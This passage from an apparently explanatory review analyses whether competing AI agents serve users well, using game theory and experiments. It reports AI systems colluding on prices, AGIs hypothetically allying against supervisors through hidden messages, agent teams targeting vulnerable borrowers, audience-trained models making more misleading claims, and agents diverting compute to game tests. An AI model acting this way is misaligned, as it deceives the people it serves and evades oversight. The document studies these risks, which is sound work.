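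Acquitting a guilty defendant is then worth 3 to the cartel and convicting him is worth only 2, so the cartel would like the judge to acquit everyone. Its best plan is to run the investigation that the defence lawyer would have run alone, which gets all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted.

| The lawyers' plan | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge | Cartel, defence counts three times | Cartel, equal weights |
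|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the truth | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 10/3 | 2 |
| Conceal | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 | 11/3 | 5/3 |

The cartel reveals the truth as long as neither lawyer counts more than twice as much as the other. With equal weights, for example, its total payoff is the same as the judge's, so it reveals everything. When one lawyer counts more than twice as much, the cartel prefers the guilty to be acquitted if that lawyer is the defence lawyer, or the innocent to be convicted if it is the prosecutor. It then conceals the truth, and the judge gets no more than she would without any evidence.

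A cartel's bargaining weights determine what it does, whereas the alignment weights are only a device in the proof. The user is safe if the two sets of weights are close, but nothing in the theory makes them close. The more biased the agents are, the less unequal their bargaining weights can be before the cartel misleads the user. If sales make up 60 per cent of each drug maker's utility, their agents would jointly mislead the doctor only if one agent's weight were less than a fifth of the other's. If sales make up 90 per cent, they would do so if one agent's weight were less than four fifths of the other's.

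Money is one source of unequal weights. Concealment lowers the prosecutor's payoff by 2/3 and raises the defence lawyer's by 1/3. If both valued a unit of payoff at $1, no bribe from the defence lawyer to the prosecutor could make concealment worthwhile for both. But if the defence lawyer valued it at $3, his gain would be worth $1 and the prosecutor's loss about $0.67, so any bribe between those amounts would leave both better off.

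### Deals that last because the agents meet again

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep a deal without payments, because each can later punish the other for breaking it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) model two sellers who both charge a high price until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price for ever. Economists call this strategy a *grim trigger*.

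Let $\delta$ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, so that a patient player has a $\delta$ close to 1. If a player gets $D$ per round while the deal holds, $B$ in the round in which it breaks the deal, and $P$ in every later round, it keeps the deal when

$$D\ \ge\ (1-\delta)B+\delta P,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{B-D}{B-P}.$$

Threats alone cannot sustain the lawyers' deal, however patient the lawyers are. Concealment gives the prosecutor 2/3 per case, but he can get 4/3 by always revealing the truth, and the defence lawyer cannot stop him. The same holds for any single user if the market alignment condition is exact and every agent can tell her everything. The weighted sum of the agents' utilities is then highest when she is fully informed, so any concealment that hurts her leaves at least one agent worse off than full revelation would.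 That agent can reveal everything in every round, and no rival can punish it by making her forget. Repetition therefore does not weaken the guarantee if the agents are equally patient and make no side payments.

But a lasting deal is possible in two of the earlier examples. In the simulated market with three diseases, all three agents would rather everyone get the mild treatment than the right drug for their disease. In the outbreak with two towns, both agents gain if neither doctor learns the strain.

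| | Agent's payoff while the deal holds | When it breaks the deal | Afterwards | Smallest δ that sustains the deal | User's utility with competition | With the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild treatment for all three diseases | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Neither town's doctor learns the strain | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The market with three diseases fails the full alignment condition but meets the weaker one, which concerns only equilibrium outcomes and the user's best actions. The weaker condition therefore does not protect against repeated play. In the outbreak, personalised models protected both doctors when the agents met once. If the agents meet repeatedly and each values the next outbreak at least half as much as the present one, they can keep both doctors ignorant even with personalised models.

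### Would misaligned systems side with one another?

Some people hope to control advanced AI systems by setting them against each other, for example by having one supervise another. Thane Ruthenis argues against this in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post about artificial general intelligences (AGIs) at least as capable as people. He describes three ways such systems might reach a deal without their supervisors knowing. They might reason so similarly that each can predict what the others will do without communicating. They might inspect one another's code and agree to build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. Or they might hide messages in ordinary text.

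His main argument does not need any of these. Powerful parties who hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, and he thinks this is because they can negotiate with each other faster than the weak can negotiate with them. In his story, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The two powers meet many times between the tribe's meetings with either one, and end up making each other better offers than the tribe can.

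One critic of the post replies that AI systems would probably be misaligned to different degrees, so the partly aligned ones might form a coalition around the human interests they share, and the others might form a rival coalition. Ruthenis concedes that he had not addressed the strongest version of the opposing view. The critic also points out that colonial powers mostly fought one another and that tribes did take sides, with the Cherokee faring much better than the Pequot. Another reply is that engineers can run a system as a service that answers each request and keeps no memory of it. Such a system would have no information about who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and it would have little opportunity to bargain.

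Ruthenis assumes that none of the systems cares about people. No weighted sum of their utilities is likely to come close to a human user's utility, so his scenario mostly lies outside the theorem. His successor system is a cartel with explicit bargaining weights, and it would serve people only if those weights happened to be close to the alignment weights. His point about hidden messages applies beyond this scenario. Collina and colleagues give the agents in their game no direct contact, but one strategy they suggest is for the user to show the most promising answer to the other models and ask for critiques. Any message hidden in that answer would then reach the other models through her.

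### Experiments with pricing agents

Most experiments on collusion between language models have them set prices. Keppo and colleagues used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and told them to maximise profit over either a long horizon ("patient" agents) or a short one. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. Two patient agents settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of the two had a short horizon, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With three patient agents, prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five.

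More sellers do not always bring prices down this far. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies at its lowest reasoning setting. The prompt asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. The agents could not communicate, but they saw everyone's prices for the previous 20 rounds. Lee ran 20 markets of each kind and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers captured. In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

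| Models in the market | Extra profit captured | Markets with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The GPT agents did badly because they charged too much and lost customers. Their average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05. The four Claude agents averaged 1.91, about 44 per cent above the competitive price of 1.33.

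Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the extra profit on average, compared with 40 per cent for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model looked much more competitive, but this result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures. A user who buys from several providers to get a variety of biases cannot assume that this will also keep the models from coordinating.

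From round 31 on, Claude and Gemini agents cut their prices after only about one in five new undercuts by a rival, so the high prices did not depend on firm punishment such as a grim trigger. An agent willing to undercut could profit from this. DeepSeek agents, which discussed undercutting far more often than the others, took the largest share of the extra profit in mixed markets. Passive agents may therefore be charging high prices out of habit, and a more aggressive competitor might drive those prices down.

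*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that changing what DeepSeek-V3.1 agents earned, or whom they competed against, reduced collusion more than telling them not to collude. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding an active new competitor pushed them below it.

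These experiments show that language models can coordinate without communicating. They are weaker evidence about whether agents would jointly mislead a user, because high prices benefit every seller, while concealment under exact market alignment always leaves at least one agent worse off.

Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues show in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They compared single agents with teams on 12 business and software tasks, and the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics in every task. When a bank asked for more profitable loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target vulnerable borrowers, while a team of copies proposed finding customers in poor areas and refinancing their loans automatically. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical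 concerns. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in each team shared a goal, so the study is not evidence of collusion between rivals.

### Agents that adapt while people use them

Memory makes collusion easier, because an agent that forgets every conversation cannot punish a rival for an earlier one. It also weakens the case for treating deployment as commitment. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues justify commitment by the slow pace of training, since a user can try out several finished models before any provider can build a new one. An agent that keeps learning during use can change its behaviour faster than she can learn what its answers mean. (Companies can still remember what their rivals did from one release to the next, even if their models cannot.)

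The proof relies on commitment because the user must be able to see when an agent switches to a more helpful rule. Without commitment, she has only her expectations to guide her. If she expects an agent's messages to be worthless, she ignores them, and the agent then gains nothing by making them informative. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which the conversation is useless, even when the agent shares her aims exactly, so the guarantee cannot hold in every equilibrium.

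Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, can't be verified and aren't binding. Crawford and Sobel analyzed the case of one sender in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a patient needs a dose somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The doctor wants to give exactly that dose, the agent advising her wants her to give 0.1 more, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the dose they want. If she believed whatever the agent said, it would always overstate the dose by 0.1, so she can't take its number at face value.

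In the most informative equilibrium, the agent says only whether the right dose is below or above 0.3, and the doctor gives 0.15 or 0.65. A patient who needs exactly 0.3 is the borderline case, because the agent would like him to get 0.4, halfway between the two doses. The agent can convey less as its bias grows, and nothing once it wants the patient to get 0.25 more than he needs.

A second sender can change this. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that if a decision has more than one dimension and the senders' biases point in different directions, there can be an equilibrium in which the receiver learns everything, however strong the biases are. Suppose the doctor must set the doses of two drugs, A and B, and each maker's agent wants more of its own drug but the correct dose of the other. She asks A's agent only about the dose of B, and B's agent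 only about the dose of A, so neither has any reason to lie.

Opposing biases help the user here, as in the theorem on competition, but Battaglini's result establishes only that a good equilibrium exists. There is also an equilibrium in which the conversation is useless. The good equilibrium is vulnerable to collusion, because the agents can both gain by lying together even though neither gains by lying alone. Suppose each agent wants $b$ more of its own drug. If both answer truthfully, each loses $b^2$. If each overstates the dose of the other's drug by $b/2$ and the doctor believes them, each loses only $b^2/4+b^2/4=b^2/2$.

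### Reaching an equilibrium

Even independent agents with firm commitments may not find their best policies. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider senders who each send one message. A lone sender can find its best policy efficiently with a standard linear programme. With two senders, finding one's best reply to the other, or even a close approximation of it, is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This is because each message from the other sender leaves the receiver with a different belief, so a sender must design one policy that works for many possible beliefs.

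Collina and colleagues cite this theorem as a result about the receiver's best response, but it concerns the sender's. In Hossain and colleagues' model, the receiver only has to update her belief and choose an action.

Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Hossain and colleagues prove that it is *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, even with two senders, two states and four actions. Their proof requires many possible messages, particular rules for breaking ties, and a receiver who is indifferent between her best actions in some state. If she has a single best action in every state, an equilibrium that reveals it is easy to construct, and the messages can be short. For example, five agents can identify the best of 16 drugs with one yes-or-no answer each. Four agents each report one binary digit of the drug's number, and the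 fifth reports whether the number of yeses among those four is odd. Any four answers determine the fifth, so the receiver can still identify the best drug if any one agent changes its rule.

These hardness results weaken the main theorem less than they appear to, because its proof requires only that no agent would gain by switching to the rule an aligned agent would use, not that agents find their best replies. When messages can convey everything an agent knows, that rule is to tell the user all of it. A provider would then meet the requirement if it regularly checked whether it would gain from full disclosure and adopted it whenever it would.

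Training in small steps may never make this check. Suppose both drug makers' agents answer at random, drug A suits 30 per cent of patients, and the doctor prescribes B to everyone. If A's agent becomes slightly more likely to recommend A to the patients it suits, the doctor still prescribes B to everyone, so the agent gains nothing, even though it would gain 0.30 by revealing the whole truth.

Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for *local* equilibria of this kind, in which no sender gains from a small change to its policy. In games with random payoffs, the local equilibria they found typically gave every sender more than full revelation would. This could not happen under exact market alignment if every agent had a positive weight, because the user would then do better than with full information, which is impossible. But the drug-maker example shows that a local equilibrium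 can still be bad for the user even when market alignment is exact.

Agents might also reach an equilibrium through trial and error in the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes can last, not which one a given learning process will reach. The researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Most pairs ended up near the competitive price, but algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to get there. One of these, paired with a copy of itself, still kept prices near the maximum after ten million rounds.

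Language models adapted faster, but the prices they reached depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that set a price every round after seeing the full price history, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that received only summaries and revised their pricing policy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

In Collina and colleagues' game, a round in which agents can change their rules corresponds to a new model release. At one release a month, 100,000 rounds would take more than 8,000 years. Providers can try many more rules in simulation, but the results will only be as good as their predictions of how users and rivals respond.

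## When agents compete to be chosen

In the selection game, agents gain only from what the user does. But AI companies earn most of their revenue from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, so they also gain when people pick their product, whatever those people then decide.

### A reward for winning the user

Suppose agent $i$ receives an extra reward $r_i\ge 0$ if the user picks it. Collina and colleagues do not treat this case, but their proof extends to it. Take an equilibrium in which the user picks agent $j$ and gets less than the aligned benchmark $V^*$. Any agent that switched to the aligned agent's rule $C^*$ would then win her. Agent $j$ has its reward before and after such a switch, so its inequality stays the same. Every other agent would gain the reward as well, and in equilibrium it still does not want to switch, so

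$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[U_i]+r_i\le\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[U_i].$$

Multiplying by the alignment weights and adding up, as before, gives

$$\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[u]\ \ge\ V^*-2\varepsilon+\sum_{i\ne j}w_i r_i .$$

The reward therefore strengthens the guarantee. For example, with an alignment error of 0.05 and two agents with weights of ½ each, a reward of 0.2 reduces the allowed loss to zero.

A large enough reward for being chosen makes the market alignment condition unnecessary. An agent's utility from the user's action lies between 0 and 1, so switching to $C^*$ can lower that utility by at most 1. If the reward is greater than 1, an agent she has not picked always prefers to offer $C^*$ and be chosen. Two agents with no interest in her patients would then serve her as well as an aligned one, much as two shops selling the same product undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

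Good service also costs money, for computing time or expert data, for example. If offering $C^*$ costs agent $i$ up to $d_i$ more than what it does now, its inequality becomes $\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[U_i]-d_i\le\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[U_i]$. Without rewards, the user is then guaranteed

$$\mathbb E_{\text{eq}}[u]\ \ge\ V^*-2\varepsilon-\sum_i w_i d_i .$$

The weights grow with the agents' bias. If sales make up nine tenths of each drug maker's utility, the weights add up to 10, so a cost of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2.

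In the earlier market, where drug A suits 30 per cent of patients, the cost of informing the doctor can do damage by keeping both agents silent. When both are silent, A's agent would gain 0.30 by informing her and B's agent would gain nothing, so neither informs her if doing so costs 0.35. A reward of more than 0.35 for holding her contract would end the silence, because whichever agent lacked the contract could profitably win it by telling her the truth.

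### When she misjudges what she is getting

These results assume that the user knows how good each agent is. If her evaluation of any rule can be off by up to $e$, her loss can reach the larger of $2\varepsilon$ and $2e$. Rewards reduce $2\varepsilon$ but not $2e$, because an agent trying to be chosen maximises her *estimate* of its value.

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two AI systems. The first gives the right advice 80 per cent of the time, and she estimates its accuracy correctly. The second is right only 65 per cent of the time but sounds so confident that she estimates its accuracy at 85 per cent, so she picks it. An agent with a stake in her patients' health still has some reason to offer the first system, but an agent that earns only from her subscription does not.

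The error $e$ must also cover every rule an agent could adopt, including rules a provider has tuned to score well with the user. For example, a doctor might judge ordinary systems to within a few points and still misjudge one trained on the reactions of thousands of doctors.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to these sources.

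For every product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 characters, all played by gpt-4o-mini, each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains it to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* also trains it to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

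El and Zou measured success by having the trained model compete with its untrained version on new items, where a score of 50 per cent is a draw. They measured harm by having gpt-4o check each message separately. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Misleading" means deceptive selling in the first task and figures that do not appear in the source in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading messages before | After |
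|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. Populist language rose from 27 to 30 per cent of Qwen's speeches and from 23 to 25 per cent of Llama's. Encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts also rose, but stayed below 2 per cent. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented figures after training with either method.

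Each change was typically small. After text feedback, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic than the results behind them. They report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but there were no actual sales. The sales figure is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure comes from Llama after text feedback. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of the total, and three checks of the untrained model's pitches gave results ranging from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent. The election figures also combine separate results, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise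 in disinformation. The strongest result is for social media, where the 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation come from the same model and method.

Harm sometimes increased without much gain in success. Rejection fine-tuning raised the rate of deceptive pitches from Qwen by 57 per cent, from about nine to fourteen in a thousand, but barely changed its win rate.

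El and Zou checked some of this with people. For 49 products, participants compared pitches from the untrained Llama with pitches from the version trained on text feedback. They preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. The 925 choices came from only 38 people, but the statistical test treats them as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Participants judged only which pitch made them more likely to buy, so the study did not measure whether false claims persuaded them. Human annotators agreed with gpt-4o's labels on 88 of 100 messages, and agreed least often about encouragement of dangerous acts.

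The audience is a weak point. Some of its members were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often, and deceptive selling still rose by 18 per cent on average and populist language by 19 per cent. But invented figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. El and Zou also acknowledge that real customers can look things up and stop buying from a seller who misled them.

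The experiment is also less about competition than its framing suggests. Each model learned from choices between two of its own messages, and no rival adapted in response or pointed out its errors. A monopolist that trained its model on customer approval could get the same result. The experiment does support the step from misjudgement to harm. When a simulated audience rewards the more appealing message and nobody checks the facts, training can make a model less accurate even when it is instructed to be accurate.

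### Can people tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones?

Larger experiments with human listeners suggest that they often can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of its four studies, each persuader argued for a British policy, and listeners rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Listeners did not know whether their partner was human.

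| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth study, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence.

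The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Good arguments ought to change minds, so a large shift in opinion does not by itself mean that listeners made a mistake. More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders were also more closely related to the total number of claims than to the number of accurate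 ones.

These findings imply a large $e$ for a user who picks an agent by how informative it seems. A provider that wants to be picked gains from adding claims but gains little from checking them. The hospital that scores systems on cases with known outcomes is in a much better position than the doctor who relies on her impression of a conversation.

Some features of the study limit what it implies for a market. The models had instructions to persuade, the listeners were strangers with little at stake, and each heard only one side. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The fading would do little to protect a patient whose doctor writes a prescription right after the conversation, but it suggests that a provider would have to keep persuading a customer to keep her.

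### A platform that improves as more people use it

Competition for users can also fail when users judge quality perfectly. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that learn what to recommend from their users' experiences. Each platform commits to a learning algorithm, each user joins one platform, and a platform's payoff is its number of users. With a single user, competition gives that user the best service any available algorithm could provide. A large reward for being picked has the same effect in the selection game.

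When there are many users, a platform's quality depends on its data as well as its algorithm. Let $R_A(n)$ be what each user gets from algorithm $A$ when $n$ people use it. The following numbers, for a market with 1,000 users, show what can go wrong.

| | With one user | With 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Established platform | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| New platform with a better algorithm | 0.65 | 0.90 |

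Everyone starts on the established platform and gets 0.70. The new platform has a better algorithm for any given number of users, and everyone would get 0.90 if they all moved there together. Nobody moves, because anyone who moved alone would get 0.65.

Under mild assumptions about the algorithms, users get at least the best $R_A(1)$ and at most the best $R_A(N)$ in every equilibrium, where $N$ is the number of users. Every value in between occurs in some equilibrium. If these two algorithms are the best available, users could get anywhere from 0.65 to 0.90. Competition rules out very bad service, but it does not ensure that users benefit from one another's data. Advertising or other income that conflicts with users' interests could push the market towards the lower end of the range.

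Making the platforms share their data removes the established platform's advantage but creates a different problem. Someone has to try uncertain options to learn how good they are, but each user would rather join a platform that avoids these options and learns from the other platform's experiments. Both platforms therefore experiment too little. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases in which every symmetric equilibrium gives users worse service than the best possible.

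The more AI agents learn from their users, the more this applies to them. In Collina and colleagues' model, agents already have their information before anyone consults them, so a newcomer with a better rule wins immediately. A medical system that improves with feedback from thousands of clinics is closer to the platform model, and a doctor may stay with it even when a newcomer has a better rule.

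### Better predictions and worse service

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, by Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), describes another failure, in a market where providers predict what each user needs and try to attract as many users as possible. Each user chooses a provider that predicted correctly, if there is one. Better data lets any single provider make fewer mistakes, but it can leave more users with no provider that predicts their needs correctly.

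The paper's simplest example has three providers, which could be film services that each recommend either a thriller or a comedy. At first the services know only that 60 per cent of all users want a thriller and the rest want a comedy. If all three recommended thrillers, each would get a third of the users, and one of them could raise its share to 40 per cent by switching to comedies. In equilibrium, two services recommend thrillers and the third recommends comedies, so everyone finds a suitable film.

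Then the services get data that splits the users into two equal groups.

| What the services know | Users who want a thriller | What they recommend in equilibrium | Users without a suitable film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 60% | Two thrillers, one comedy | 0% |
| The user is in group 1 | 40% | One thriller, two comedies | 0% |
| The user is in group 2 | 80% | Three thrillers | 20% |

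In group 2, a service that switched to comedies would get 20 per cent of the users instead of a third, so none switches, and the comedy fans in that group get no suitable film. The better data have therefore raised the share of all users without a suitable film from 0 to 10 per cent, even though they cut a lone service's error rate, known as the *Bayes risk*, from 40 to 30 per cent.

With two possible answers and $m$ providers, a minority gets service only if its share of its group is above $1/m$. If $\alpha(x)$ is the minority's share among users who look like $x$ to the providers, the proportion of users with no correct prediction is

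$$\mathbb E\big[\alpha(x)\cdot \mathbf 1[\alpha(x)<1/m]\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. (Exact ties are left out.) More providers help. With six, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent, and the comedy fans in group 2 get their film. The researchers also found cases of better data and worse service in simulations with image classifiers.

The result requires users who can recognise the right prediction, which is plausible for films but much less so for diagnoses. A user who had to pick one service in advance, without knowing what she would want, would get a wrong prediction 40 per cent of the time before the new data and 30 per cent after it, so the new data would help her. Conversation also weakens the result, because a user who knows she wants a comedy can say so.

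A similar effect appears when platforms choose among ready-made generative models. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), adding a uniformly strong model can lead competing platforms to converge on it, at the expense of users with minority tastes. A platform can earn more from a small quality advantage with the largest group of users than from serving the others. Having more models or platforms therefore doesn't necessarily improve users' welfare or increase the variety of models on offer.

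### Debate, where agents want only to win

In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI debaters are rewarded only for persuading a human judge to choose them. They have no stake in what the judge does afterwards, so the market alignment condition cannot be applied, and the outcome depends on the judge. The hope, as Collina and colleagues summarise it, is that honesty is the equilibrium strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

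An example shows why refuting a lie might be easy. Suppose a debater claims that 312 of the 1,024 patients in a trial recovered, when the true number is 300. An honest opponent asks for separate totals for the first and second halves of the list of patients. At least one of these totals must be false, and the opponent disputes that one. Each round halves the list again, so after ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single patient. The judge can then catch the lie by reading that patient's record, without checking the other 1,023.

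This works because the honest debater always knows which half is wrong. But a dishonest debater could present an argument with a thousand plausible steps, one of them false, and finding the false step would take more computing power than either side has. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to show where the argument fails, and the judge cannot tell an argument with no errors from one whose error nobody has found. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

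Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and does not have to locate any error. The three researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The protocol still has difficulty with arguments that depend on every step being exactly right.

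These protocols also need a judge who is reliable on the small questions that remain. Suppose a lie beats an honest answer before a given judge with probability $p$, and two lies, or two honest answers, are equally likely to win. Against an honest opponent, an agent wins with probability $p$ by lying and ½ by being honest. Against a liar, it wins with probability ½ by lying and $1-p$ by being honest. Whatever the opponent does, the agent therefore does better by being honest if $p$ is below ½ and by lying if $p$ is above ½.

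The persuasion experiments do not measure $p$, because they left out the rebuttals that a debate allows. El and Zou's audience compared two messages without any rebuttal, and Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners heard only one persuader. People who miss a false claim on their own might still recognise it once a rival points it out and shows them the evidence.

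## When agents compete for resources across an economy

An AI adviser can harm someone only by influencing what she believes. AI agents that run businesses also produce goods, trade and hold resources, so they can leave people worse off without persuading them of anything.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Under the *first welfare theorem*, a standard result in economics about competition for resources, a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if every party takes prices as given, always wants more of something and can trade everything it cares about, and if no party's choices affect another except through prices. Effects that bypass prices, such as pollution, are called *externalities*. The theorem also assumes that nobody can seize what others own.

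The proof is short when the parties only trade goods that already exist. Suppose some other division of the goods made one party better off and nobody worse off. The party that gains could not have afforded its new goods at the market prices, or it would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, because otherwise those parties could have bought the new goods and spent the money left over on something better. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both contain the same goods.

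The theorem applies to every party's aims, including those of an AI agent that trades for its own benefit. Suppose a person and an AI agent share 100 units of energy, and both always want more. A split of 99 units for the agent and 1 for the person is efficient, because neither can get more without leaving the other with less.

What people get depends on what they own and what they can sell. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work with two kilowatt-hours of electricity and has no other running costs, no employer will pay that person more for the hour than the electricity costs. Someone who owns land or power stations may still live well. A government could in principle redistribute ownership and then let the market work, but it would need the power and the will to do so.

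### Agents that divert their owners' computing power

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its firm's capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score from the unauthorised task that is worth nothing to the owner. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. Diversion also harms other firms, because a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity across the economy.

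If a firm has capacity $A$, its agent chooses the diverted amount $b$ to maximise

$$m\,\Pi(A-b)+\psi\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{b}{b_0}\Big),$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, $m$ is the share of profit that the owner can expect to keep given the risk of disaster, and $\psi$ measures how much the agent values the score. The constant $b_0$ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

When all the agents divert more capacity from useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful capacity then adds more to profit, which discourages further diversion. The risk of disaster has the opposite effect because it reduces the profit an owner can expect to keep but doesn't change the agent's score, so each agent has more reason to divert when it expects others to do so.

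In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, and the same agents have three possible equilibria. The table gives people's expected income as a fraction of what they would get if no agent diverted anything.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected human income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.02 |

Less competition would help in this example. A single company controlling every firm's agent would account for the damage to all the firms and, with these numbers, would divert nothing. Without the risk of disaster, however, concentration makes diversion worse, because a large controller takes into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay.

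Firms may also install too much AI capacity, since each ignores how a general expansion raises wages and the risk of disaster. In a numerical example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. With two sectors, this conclusion can reverse. If device makers install more capacity, devices become plentiful and the software used with them becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, and the software firms' agents return to useful work. A small expansion of one sector raised human welfare in 25 of the 27 variants Pinter tried.

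Good and bad equilibria can coexist only if a disaster cuts profits by a larger proportion than it cuts the agents' scores. If it cut both in the same proportion, expecting others to divert would give an agent no extra reason to do so. Nobody has measured how real agents value such scores. Pinter asked four language models to guess plausible numbers, and their central guesses imply a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion.

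### Rival AIs bidding for human cooperation

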